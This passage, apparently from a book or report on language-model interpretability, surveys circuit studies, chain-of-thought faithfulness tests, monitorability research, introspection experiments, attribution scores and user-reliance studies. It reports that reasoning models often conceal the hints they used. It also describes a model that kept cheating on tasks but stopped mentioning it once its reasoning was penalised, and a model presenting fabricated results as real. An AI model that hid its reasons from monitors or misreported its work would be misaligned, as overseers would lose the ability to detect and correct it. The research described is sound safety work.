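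Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the complete model failed on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. These results are stronger evidence than most circuit studies provide, because the explanation predicted an error on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers examined three circuits closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They don't expect anyone to train a leading chatbot this way.

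To learn about ordinary models, they also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary four-layer one, using "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, in a larger model. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

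### Explaining individual weights

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else in other texts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. Their software removes one weight, finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write rules for when the weight matters. It then removes the weight everywhere except where a rule applies and measures how much of the lost performance returns.

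The calculation resembles activation patching. If removing the weight raises the model's loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75%, and restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens.

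In repeated tests on new text, about 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a short description that reliably passed. The share was 9.6% for another sparse model, trained on simple stories, 1.5% for an ordinary model of the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights. Sparse training helps a great deal, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes. A passing description shows when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it contributes.

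Parameter decomposition tries to make the weights of ordinary models readable by splitting them into simpler components. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with weights of 3 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second. These weights are the sum of two components:

| | First row | Second row | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | Both inputs |
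| Component A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | The sum of the inputs |
| Component B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | The difference between the inputs |

If both inputs are 1, component A outputs 4 and 4, and component B outputs 0 and 0, so removing B would not change the result. If the inputs are 1 and −1, only B affects the result. Each component's function is spread across several weights. There are endless ways to split a set of weights, so researchers train a decomposition in which each component is simple and the network uses only a few of them for each input.

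The components would be parts of the model's own weights rather than of a substitute network. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a decomposition might reflect what its own training rewards instead of what the model does. Heimersheim helped develop one of the first versions of the method in 2025. A year later, he and Marin-Llobet wrote that researchers still had not found a readable way to divide up the weights of ordinary models.

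## Whether a chatbot's account of its reasons is true

Tracing a reply through a network takes an expert hours and requires access to the weights. Most users instead ask the chatbot why it answered as it did and get a clear explanation within seconds. Researchers can check such an explanation if they have also traced the calculation, and in the best-known case the explanation didn't match the calculation.

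### A correct sum with a wrong explanation

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and made an attribution graph of its answer, 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum. The other worked out only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

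When asked how it got the answer, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it gives the right result, but the attribution graph contained no such step. Attribution graphs always leave part of the calculation unexplained, so this one could have missed some carrying. But carrying the 1 would give the exact tens digit, so the network would have little need for an estimate.

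Claude probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting "95" after "36 + 59 =", whatever calculation it uses. It also rewards the network for imitating people's explanations of sums, which describe carrying the one. Neither reward depends on whether the explanation matches the network's own method.

Some small transformers trained on addition do it by carrying, with one layer adding the digits in each position and the next working out where to carry a 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix. They think these models instead add by a version of the Clock method that the small network used on its circles. All of these networks could learn to write the schoolbook explanation about carrying, but it would be true of only some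 of them.

### Why the explanation is more generated text

The network generates an explanation in the same way as any other reply. Some information about the original calculation is still available, because attention layers can use the vectors from earlier positions. But each attention layer can use only what the layers before it produced at those positions. If the network took a step in layer 40 while answering, it can use the result only from layer 41 onwards while explaining. Even when the information is available, the network may not have learned to use it in explanations.

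The explanation also has to fit the words already in the conversation, and those words alone can be enough to produce it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 choices with no generally accepted answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the beginning of its reply, choosing the option it normally rejected. In 88% of cases, Claude went on to argue for that option. Its arguments can't have been the reason for that choice, because the researchers had made it.

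Claude did not defend every answer that researchers wrote for it. When they began its reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person it was about, Claude nearly always corrected the statement or stopped. It argued for the answer it was given only 3% of the time.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many chatbots now write out a chain of thought before their final answer. Because every token becomes part of the input for later ones, this reasoning can help cause the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the network may reach the answer by another route and write reasoning that leads to the same answer without causing it. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) therefore consider it unclear whether the reasoning shown to users is faithful to how the model reached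 its answer.

Researchers often use a hint to test this:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a clue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the clue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues reported early tests of chatbots' explanations in the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Both clues made the models more likely to choose the option indicated. Accuracy fell most, by 36 percentage points, when the user suggested a wrong answer to GPT-3.5. The models wrote reasoning that made the wrong option sound correct. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations,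 and only one mentioned the clue.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, one of which gave the model the answer along with a message implying that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access.

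| Model | Mentioned the hint, all kinds | Mentioned the hint from unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

The rates correct for answers that would have changed by chance. Suppose a question has four options, and adding a hint moves 20% of answers to the hinted option and 2% to each of the two remaining options. About 2 of the 20 percentage points are then probably chance, so the hint accounts for 90% of the switches to the hinted option. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 27% of those switches, the corrected rate is 27/90, or 30%.

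Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Their unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain why they left out the hints. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In these tests, a model could copy an answer from a hint without working anything out, so it had no need to write about the hint. The rates therefore don't mean that three-quarters of all written reasoning is false. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, changed the test so that models had to do a complicated calculation to use the hint. When the calculation was too hard to do without writing it down, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model was using the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be less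 trustworthy for a short answer to an easy question than for the solution to a long problem.

### Useful but fragile evidence

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups argued for using a model's written reasoning as evidence. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can detect what they are looking for, such as an intention to cheat on a task. It doesn't have to be a complete account of the calculation. If a model writes about changing a test instead of fixing a program, the reader learns something important, even if the model leaves out most of the steps that led to the idea.

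There are two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative about how it reached its answer. A model may have to write down intermediate results to solve a hard problem, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Models may also tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. The second reason is weaker, since training could remove this tendency without making the model less capable.

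Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this source of evidence in several ways. Reasoning might drift away from ordinary language if training rewards only the final answer. New designs might let models reason at length in activations instead of text. Developers might also train the reasoning to look acceptable. OpenAI researchers had already tried something similar in an experiment reported in March 2025, penalising a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but often stopped writing about it. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored and consider this when deciding how to train and release the model.

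In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published such measurements in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Most of the leading models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They found no sign that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had greatly reduced monitorability.

If a developer changes the design or training in one of the ways Korbak and colleagues warn about, a new model's reasoning could be harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Test results for one model may therefore overstate how easily the next can be monitored.

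### Detecting an implanted concept

A model could give an accurate account of its reasons without writing them down first if it had some access to its own activations. Testing this is hard, because a model that has read a lot about AI can give a believable description of its inner workings without observing them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by adding something to the model's activations that it couldn't have learned about from the conversation.

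He first found a direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, using the kind of subtraction that produces persona vectors. He then told the model that researchers might have injected a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the direction to its activations. In a successful trial, the model reported an injected thought and identified the concept. For capital letters, it described something to do with loudness or shouting.

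Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never reported one. A model that tended to say yes regardless would have raised some false alarms, so the successes are hard to explain as guesses. But with only 100 control trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

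The detection rate is too low to rely on, so if Claude denies having an injected thought, it may well have missed one. Weak injections had no noticeable effect, and very strong ones confused the model. The experiment shows that Claude can sometimes report an artificial change in its activations, but not that it can report what made it choose a particular answer, which is more complicated because it involves many activations and the connections between them.

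### Concepts the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues, who work with Lindsey at Anthropic, looked for the part of a model's activations that its reports come from. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the last layer's output, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. If h is the vector in the residual stream and W is the set of weights that produces the final scores, then

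word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging matters because a vector might lead to the word "spider" in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. To score highly, it has to favour "spider" across many different texts.

Each word also has its own direction, so the researchers can swap one concept for another. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0) and the activations are (5, 1, 3). Swapping the two concepts gives (1, 5, 3), and the third number stays the same.

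#### Reports and silent reasoning

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby instead.

The researchers also tested whether Claude uses the same directions for reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

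Directions from elsewhere in the activations might have worked equally well. To test this, the researchers made vectors for concepts without using the J-lens and split each into two parts. One part was a combination of at most 25 word directions, and they call the set of all such combinations the J-space. The other part was the remainder, which contained most of the vector's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest words | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
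|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

For naming an item, the J-space part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance but produced nearly all of the effect. For the two-step questions, the remainder also had some effect, but this fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of it had passed through the J-space too.

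Gurnee and colleagues also repeated Lindsey's test with their word directions. Before injecting anything, they began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Claude's most likely guess about the thought was "elephant", although they had injected nothing. But the J-lens had shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the question, so the guess may have reflected something in its activations. When they injected a concept such as lightning during the question, Claude named it in most trials. Because the researchers had supplied the claim to have detected a thought, this tests whether Claude can identify a thought, not whether it can tell that one is there.

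#### Information the model uses but does not report

Claude can also use information without putting it into the J-space. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to count characters to know where to break each line. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the J-lens while it did this. When they swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties, Claude still broke the line in the same place.

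When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens and Claude answered "46". The same swap now changed its answer to "65". So Claude could give an accurate count on request, but its line breaks didn't depend on the representation that the answer came from. A user who asked why the line ended there might be told that it had reached 46 characters, which would be true of the text but wouldn't describe how the network placed the break.

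The researchers found the same division when they changed "Spanish" to "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also tried removing the most active word directions. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to almost nothing.

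This may help explain the addition case. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49, so it might be able to report these totals correctly. But the totals don't show how it added 4 and 17, and if that happened outside the J-space, Claude might have nothing to report except the schoolbook method. The researchers haven't tested this, and their evidence about numbers is unclear. Swapping number words often failed, either because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because its representations of them don't match the directions for the words.

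The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) also make the connection with addition in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published with the study. They point out that people have accurate introspection mainly for slow, step-by-step thought, and often make up explanations for the rest. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of two photographs, are secretly given the other, and explain why they preferred it. Claude did much the same when it argued for options the researchers had chosen. Dehaene and Naccache caution that researchers haven't yet documented this limit on introspection well enough in language models.

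In Claude, the J-lens also picked up a possible objection that its arguments alone would not have revealed. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens just after the words that committed Claude to an option it normally rejected, although Claude usually went on to defend that option. "BUT" was much weaker in the base model, and in Claude when the researchers had chosen the option it preferred.

#### What the lens can miss

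The J-lens lists only single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to name may appear in pieces or not at all. The list also doesn't show how its words are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some of the lists. They don't claim that every plan a model might carry out would show up in the J-space, because a habit reinforced strongly enough in training might bypass it, as line breaking does.

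Nanda reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are less likely to be peculiar to Claude. In his commentary, he accepts that models have some kind of working memory and that the J-lens shows it approximately. He expects the method to miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses. If "fraud" appears in the list, the model may intend a fraud, suspect one, or have an association that doesn't affect its reply.

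### Training models to explain themselves

Imitating people may not teach models to describe their own calculations, but developers could train them on descriptions that researchers have checked. Belinda Li and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers to three kinds of question: what a feature represents, how changing certain activations would affect the output, and which words of the prompt influenced the output. After fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of the same kinds.

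A model might learn to explain itself from general patterns, without special access to its own internals. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models to explain a different model. A model generally explained itself better than another model did, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that part of the improvement came from access to its own internals. But the training answers came from interpretability methods, so a model could learn to reproduce those methods' mistakes. The questions were also much narrower than the ones users ask.

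Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to a user's question in *Self-Interpretability*, also from 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between two flats or two holidays, for example, according to randomly generated preferences. One set of preferences might give natural light a weight of 0.8 and quiet a weight of 0.3. A flat that scores 5 for light and 2 for quiet then gets 4.6, and one with the scores reversed gets 3.1, so the model should choose the first. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights.

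The models could still report the weights with some accuracy. Training them on correct reports made them more accurate, even about preferences that this second round of training hadn't covered. This is good evidence that they weren't just repeating explanations from their training data. It is weaker evidence that they can explain single decisions, because a model could learn that it generally gives weight to light without being able to tell whether light decided a particular case.

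Training a model to talk about its reasons can also change those reasons. Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed and added a question asking it to reflect, for example on what the most honest next step would be. They trained the model only on suitable answers to these questions, not on how to do the tasks. Its score on a test of dishonesty about fabricated results fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even when nobody asked it to reflect. A score of 0 means the model admitted the fabrication, and 1 means it presented the results as real.

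After this training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-lens. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22, almost its original level. The model's talk of honesty had become connected to its behaviour. However, the answers used in training described what a principled assistant ought to consider, and nobody had checked them against the calculations behind the model's earlier actions.

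## What explanations do for users

A user who asks a chatbot to explain an answer often wants to know whether to believe it. An explanation can be faithful, plausible or both and still not help the user decide. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a separate quality, which researchers can measure by testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. A useful explanation should lead people to rely on a chatbot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Many explanations instead make people more likely to accept any answer.

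### Scores for the words of a prompt

Some explanations highlight the words of the prompt that mattered most, which requires a score for each word. A common score is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. To calculate it, software adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each addition changes the model's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes across all the orders.

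Suppose a model rates how positive a text is. It gives 0 to an empty text, −1 to "not", +2 to "good" and −2 to "not good". Two words have only two possible orders:

| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −1 − 0 = −1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| "good" first | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.5 | +0.5 |

The two values add up to −2, the model's rating of the whole phrase. But "good" gets a positive score even though deleting it would raise the rating from −2 to −1. A user who took the score to mean that "good" makes this text more positive would be wrong.

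The score is positive because of how Shapley values handle combinations. On their own, the two words would add up to +1, but together they give −2, so the combination has an effect of −3. The Shapley value splits this effect equally, subtracting 1.5 from each word's score. Sun describes methods that score pairs of words instead, which could show the −3 separately. Such an explanation would be more accurate but harder to read, because a prompt of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs.

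Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A prompt of 20 words has more than a million possible subsets, and the model has to process each one, so tools such as SHAP usually estimate the values. Another tool, LIME, tries random variations of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026) note in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* that this randomness makes LIME's explanations unstable.

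### What the scores can't guarantee

The trouble with "good" is not peculiar to Shapley values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about every scoring method that has two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as an empty input or the training data.
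- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each part of the input, each part's score depends only on its own contribution.

Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

A user may want to know whether a small increase in one part of the input would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, no method of answering this from such scores alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

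An input's attribution score may not show how a small change in that input would affect the output. For example, two models with a single input both output 0 at the baseline, where the input is 0, and 2 at the current input of 1. Between these points, the first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 3 at an input of 0.5 and then falls. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between a model's current and baseline outputs, so the input scores 2 in both models. But a small increase from 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

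A score of zero can be just as misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers who used Shapley values to study the rules for admitting patients to clinical trials. The researchers concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trials' measure of survival. That doesn't follow, because an input can have a score of zero and still change the output.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so scores can still be informative for particular models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. Their proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, and they say it would extend to inputs with more than a few possible values. It doesn't directly cover a word that can only be present or absent, though the "not good" example shows that scores can mislead there too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately proves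 that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs, such as words that usually occur together, can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Despite these results, scores work for linear models, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of an extremely small change. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times on changed inputs.

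Chatbot users can test what influenced a reply without special tools. Someone who suspects that a chatbot recommended a medicine because they mentioned being a nurse can ask again in new conversations, with and without that detail. Since chatbots choose their words partly at random, one comparison isn't enough. If the recommendation appeared in 60 of 100 replies with the detail and 40 of 100 without it, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. Because the difference is larger than the margin of error, the user would have good evidence that the detail affects the recommendation.

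### Written reasons and links

People may prefer an explanation in sentences to a list of scores. Mannocci and colleagues cite a pilot study in which users liked written narratives better than SHAP's charts. However, a larger experiment shows that preferring an explanation is different from making better decisions with it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so participants had good reason to consult Theta.

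The first two columns of results below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show how many of their answers would be correct overall if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time. The 90% column assumes that people would rely on a more accurate Theta just as much.

| What Theta supplied | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall, Theta right 50% | Correct overall, Theta right 90% |
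|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When participants saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the chosen questions had surprising answers, and it shouldn't be taken as typical of chatbots.

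Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When there were no links, they rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7 on average, so they evidently couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one on these subjects. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also raised their confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. It reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have revealed the mistake, from 65% to 28%.

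Links were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to argue for each answer, including the wrong ones, and had taken the links from a different product, Perplexity. The links weren't faithful explanations, since the linked pages couldn't show where Theta's answers came from, but participants could use them to check whether the answers were true.

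Users may not realise that a chatbot's supporting details don't necessarily describe how it reached its answer. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions using ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers, often because the replies listed steps or cited sources. Three others, who all knew language models well, firmly rejected this idea.

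### When people catch a mistake

Even with links and no explanation, participants answered correctly only 31.8% of the time when Theta was wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened links also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. The links may not account for the whole difference in accuracy, because participants chose whether to open them, and careful people may do better anyway. The linked pages in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes supply links that don't support their claims. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

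Some participants treated the presence of links as evidence that an answer was right. Twenty-nine wrote that they had answered differently from Theta when it supplied no links. This was a poor reason to disagree, because the researchers had attached links to right and wrong answers equally often.

An explanation could also expose a mistake by contradicting itself. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, so the gap might be partly due to those particular questions.

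The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right and how much harm its mistakes do. If Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, people would get more answers right with explanations and links than with links alone, but they would catch only 23.1% of its mistakes instead of 31.8%. That is a good trade for quiz questions, but it could be a bad one for questions about medicine doses, where one uncaught mistake may do more harm than several extra correct answers do good.

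### Confidence and visible reasoning

A chatbot could also warn users by stating how confident it is. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which researchers highlighted uncertain parts of replies or added phrases expressing doubt. They report that only some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately.

A chatbot's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it labels 80% certain are correct. Developers can't simply show users the token probabilities. In the baseball example, the network gave "ball" a probability of 0.67 and "baseball" 0.24. Both are acceptable answers, so 0.67 understates the chance that the reply will be right. The same figure could overstate that chance if the answer were a misconception common in the training data.

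Many chatbots let users read their chain of thought. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) summarises earlier research on how this affects users. Seeing correct reasoning made people more trusting and more willing to take the model's advice. But their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and less on how good the reasoning was. In other studies it cites, even unfaithful explanations increased trust. A user with a mistaken belief might therefore find bad reasoning convincing because it supports that belief.

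### The neural transparency interface

Pat Pataranutaporn's group at the MIT Media Lab has tried showing users information from inside the network. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an interface for people who create chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The interface predicts the chatbot's personality from the activations the prompt produces, before the chatbot has written anything.

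The researchers made persona vectors for eight pairs of opposite traits in a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The pairs included empathetic and unempathetic, and sycophantic and honest. If a is the list of activations at the last token of the system prompt and b is a persona vector, then

persona score = (a · b) / (length of b)

With a = (3, 1) and b = (2, 0), the score is 6/2 = 3. The software divides this by the highest score the researchers could get from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. If that highest score was 5, the interface shows the trait at 60%. Users see a sunburst diagram in which each trait has a wedge that extends further from the centre the higher its score. Desirable traits are green, potentially harmful ones red and neutral ones grey.

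To test the interface, the researchers asked 80 adults in the United States to create a chatbot for emotional support. Participants wrote a system prompt, then predicted the chatbot's traits and rated how much they trusted it. Next, 42 participants saw the sunburst diagram, while the other 38 saw only a list of definitions. Everyone could chat for ten minutes and revise the system prompt before answering more questions.

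Participants' predictions differed significantly from the persona scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. They had some idea of what their prompts would do, since their predictions for empathy correlated with the scores at 0.68. They mostly misjudged how strongly a trait would appear.

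These differences are mistakes only if the scores are right. Karny and colleagues checked the scores by having Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, but they didn't have people judge the chatbots' replies. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five pairs of traits, including empathy, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. When participants seemed to overestimate how factual their chatbot would be, the score may have been wrong instead. The researchers also acknowledge that converting participants' ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

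The experiment can't show whether the diagram helped people predict traits, because participants made their predictions before seeing it and didn't repeat them afterwards. The two groups gave similar ratings of how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, which is the closest measure. Participants who saw the diagram wrote an average of 1.64 different system prompts, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. The researchers suggest that an emotional-support chatbot may have been too easy a task to reveal a benefit.

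After the conversation, participants who had seen the diagram rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, and the others at 5.13. The researchers conclude that the diagram increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The group that saw the diagram had already reported slightly more trust before the conversation, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. The difference in final trust ratings was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. Ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time even if the diagram had no effect.

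Participants liked it, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again 6.05. One participant had asked for an honest chatbot, saw from the diagram that honesty had a low priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. The warning was correct in that case, but the overall results suggest that people seldom acted on what they saw. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the research, Pataranutaporn concludes that "transparency alone is not enough".

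### A display that follows the conversation

A system prompt isn't enough to predict everything that happens later in a conversation. In their 2026 experiment, Karny and colleagues tested a display that updates after every message. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six pairs of traits.

Each of 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot willing to play any character. Nobody saw trait scores during the first conversation. During the second, 81 again saw none, 85 saw fixed scores based on the system prompt, and 80 saw scores that changed with the conversation, along with a history of each trait and an alert for the largest change. Participants then rated the chatbot's traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with its average internal scores over the conversation.

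People who saw either display made errors that were on average 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those of people who saw none, so a randomly chosen participant with a display would do better than one without about 60% of the time. The updating display beat the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations, and displays helped most with the role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour was harder to predict. Participants without a display became more confident over the study that they could predict the chatbot, although their ratings were no more accurate. Those with a display did not become more confident, and seeing it may have made them more aware of what they didn't know. By contrast, Theta's explanations increased people's confidence even when the answer was wrong.

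However, Karny and colleagues judged accuracy by the same internal scores that the updating display showed, so participants who remembered those scores could do well without understanding the chatbot any better. The researchers reply that participants had to form an overall judgement from many readings. That is true, but participants could do so by averaging the readings from memory.

Two conversations show why the choice of standard matters. In one, a participant ignored the updating display, found the chatbot's replies very kind and gave it the highest rating for empathy. Its internal empathy score had been negative throughout, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. But a person who wants emotional support might reasonably care more about what the chatbot writes than about its internal score. In the other, a participant with the fixed display noticed that the chatbot had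 become cold after a change of subject. The internal scores, which the participant couldn't see, had fallen at the same point.

The display may also give little warning of sycophancy. In simulated conversations, messages written to make the assistant more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, but messages written to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The assistant may not have become much more sycophantic, or the score may not have captured the change.

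A better test would be whether people who see the display are more likely to notice bad advice or reject a false claim, as judged by someone who hasn't seen the scores. Theta's links passed such a test because participants could check its answers against other sources. Users have no similar way to check a persona score, so they have to trust whoever built the display.

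## What the law requires to be explained

Users who can't check an explanation may still have a legal right to a correct one. In the European Union and the United States, this right depends mainly on what a company does with a system's output. A lender usually has to explain why it refused a loan, whether it used a neural network, a points table or a clerk, but a company usually doesn't have to explain to a user why its chatbot wrote a strange reply.

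### Automated decisions in the EU

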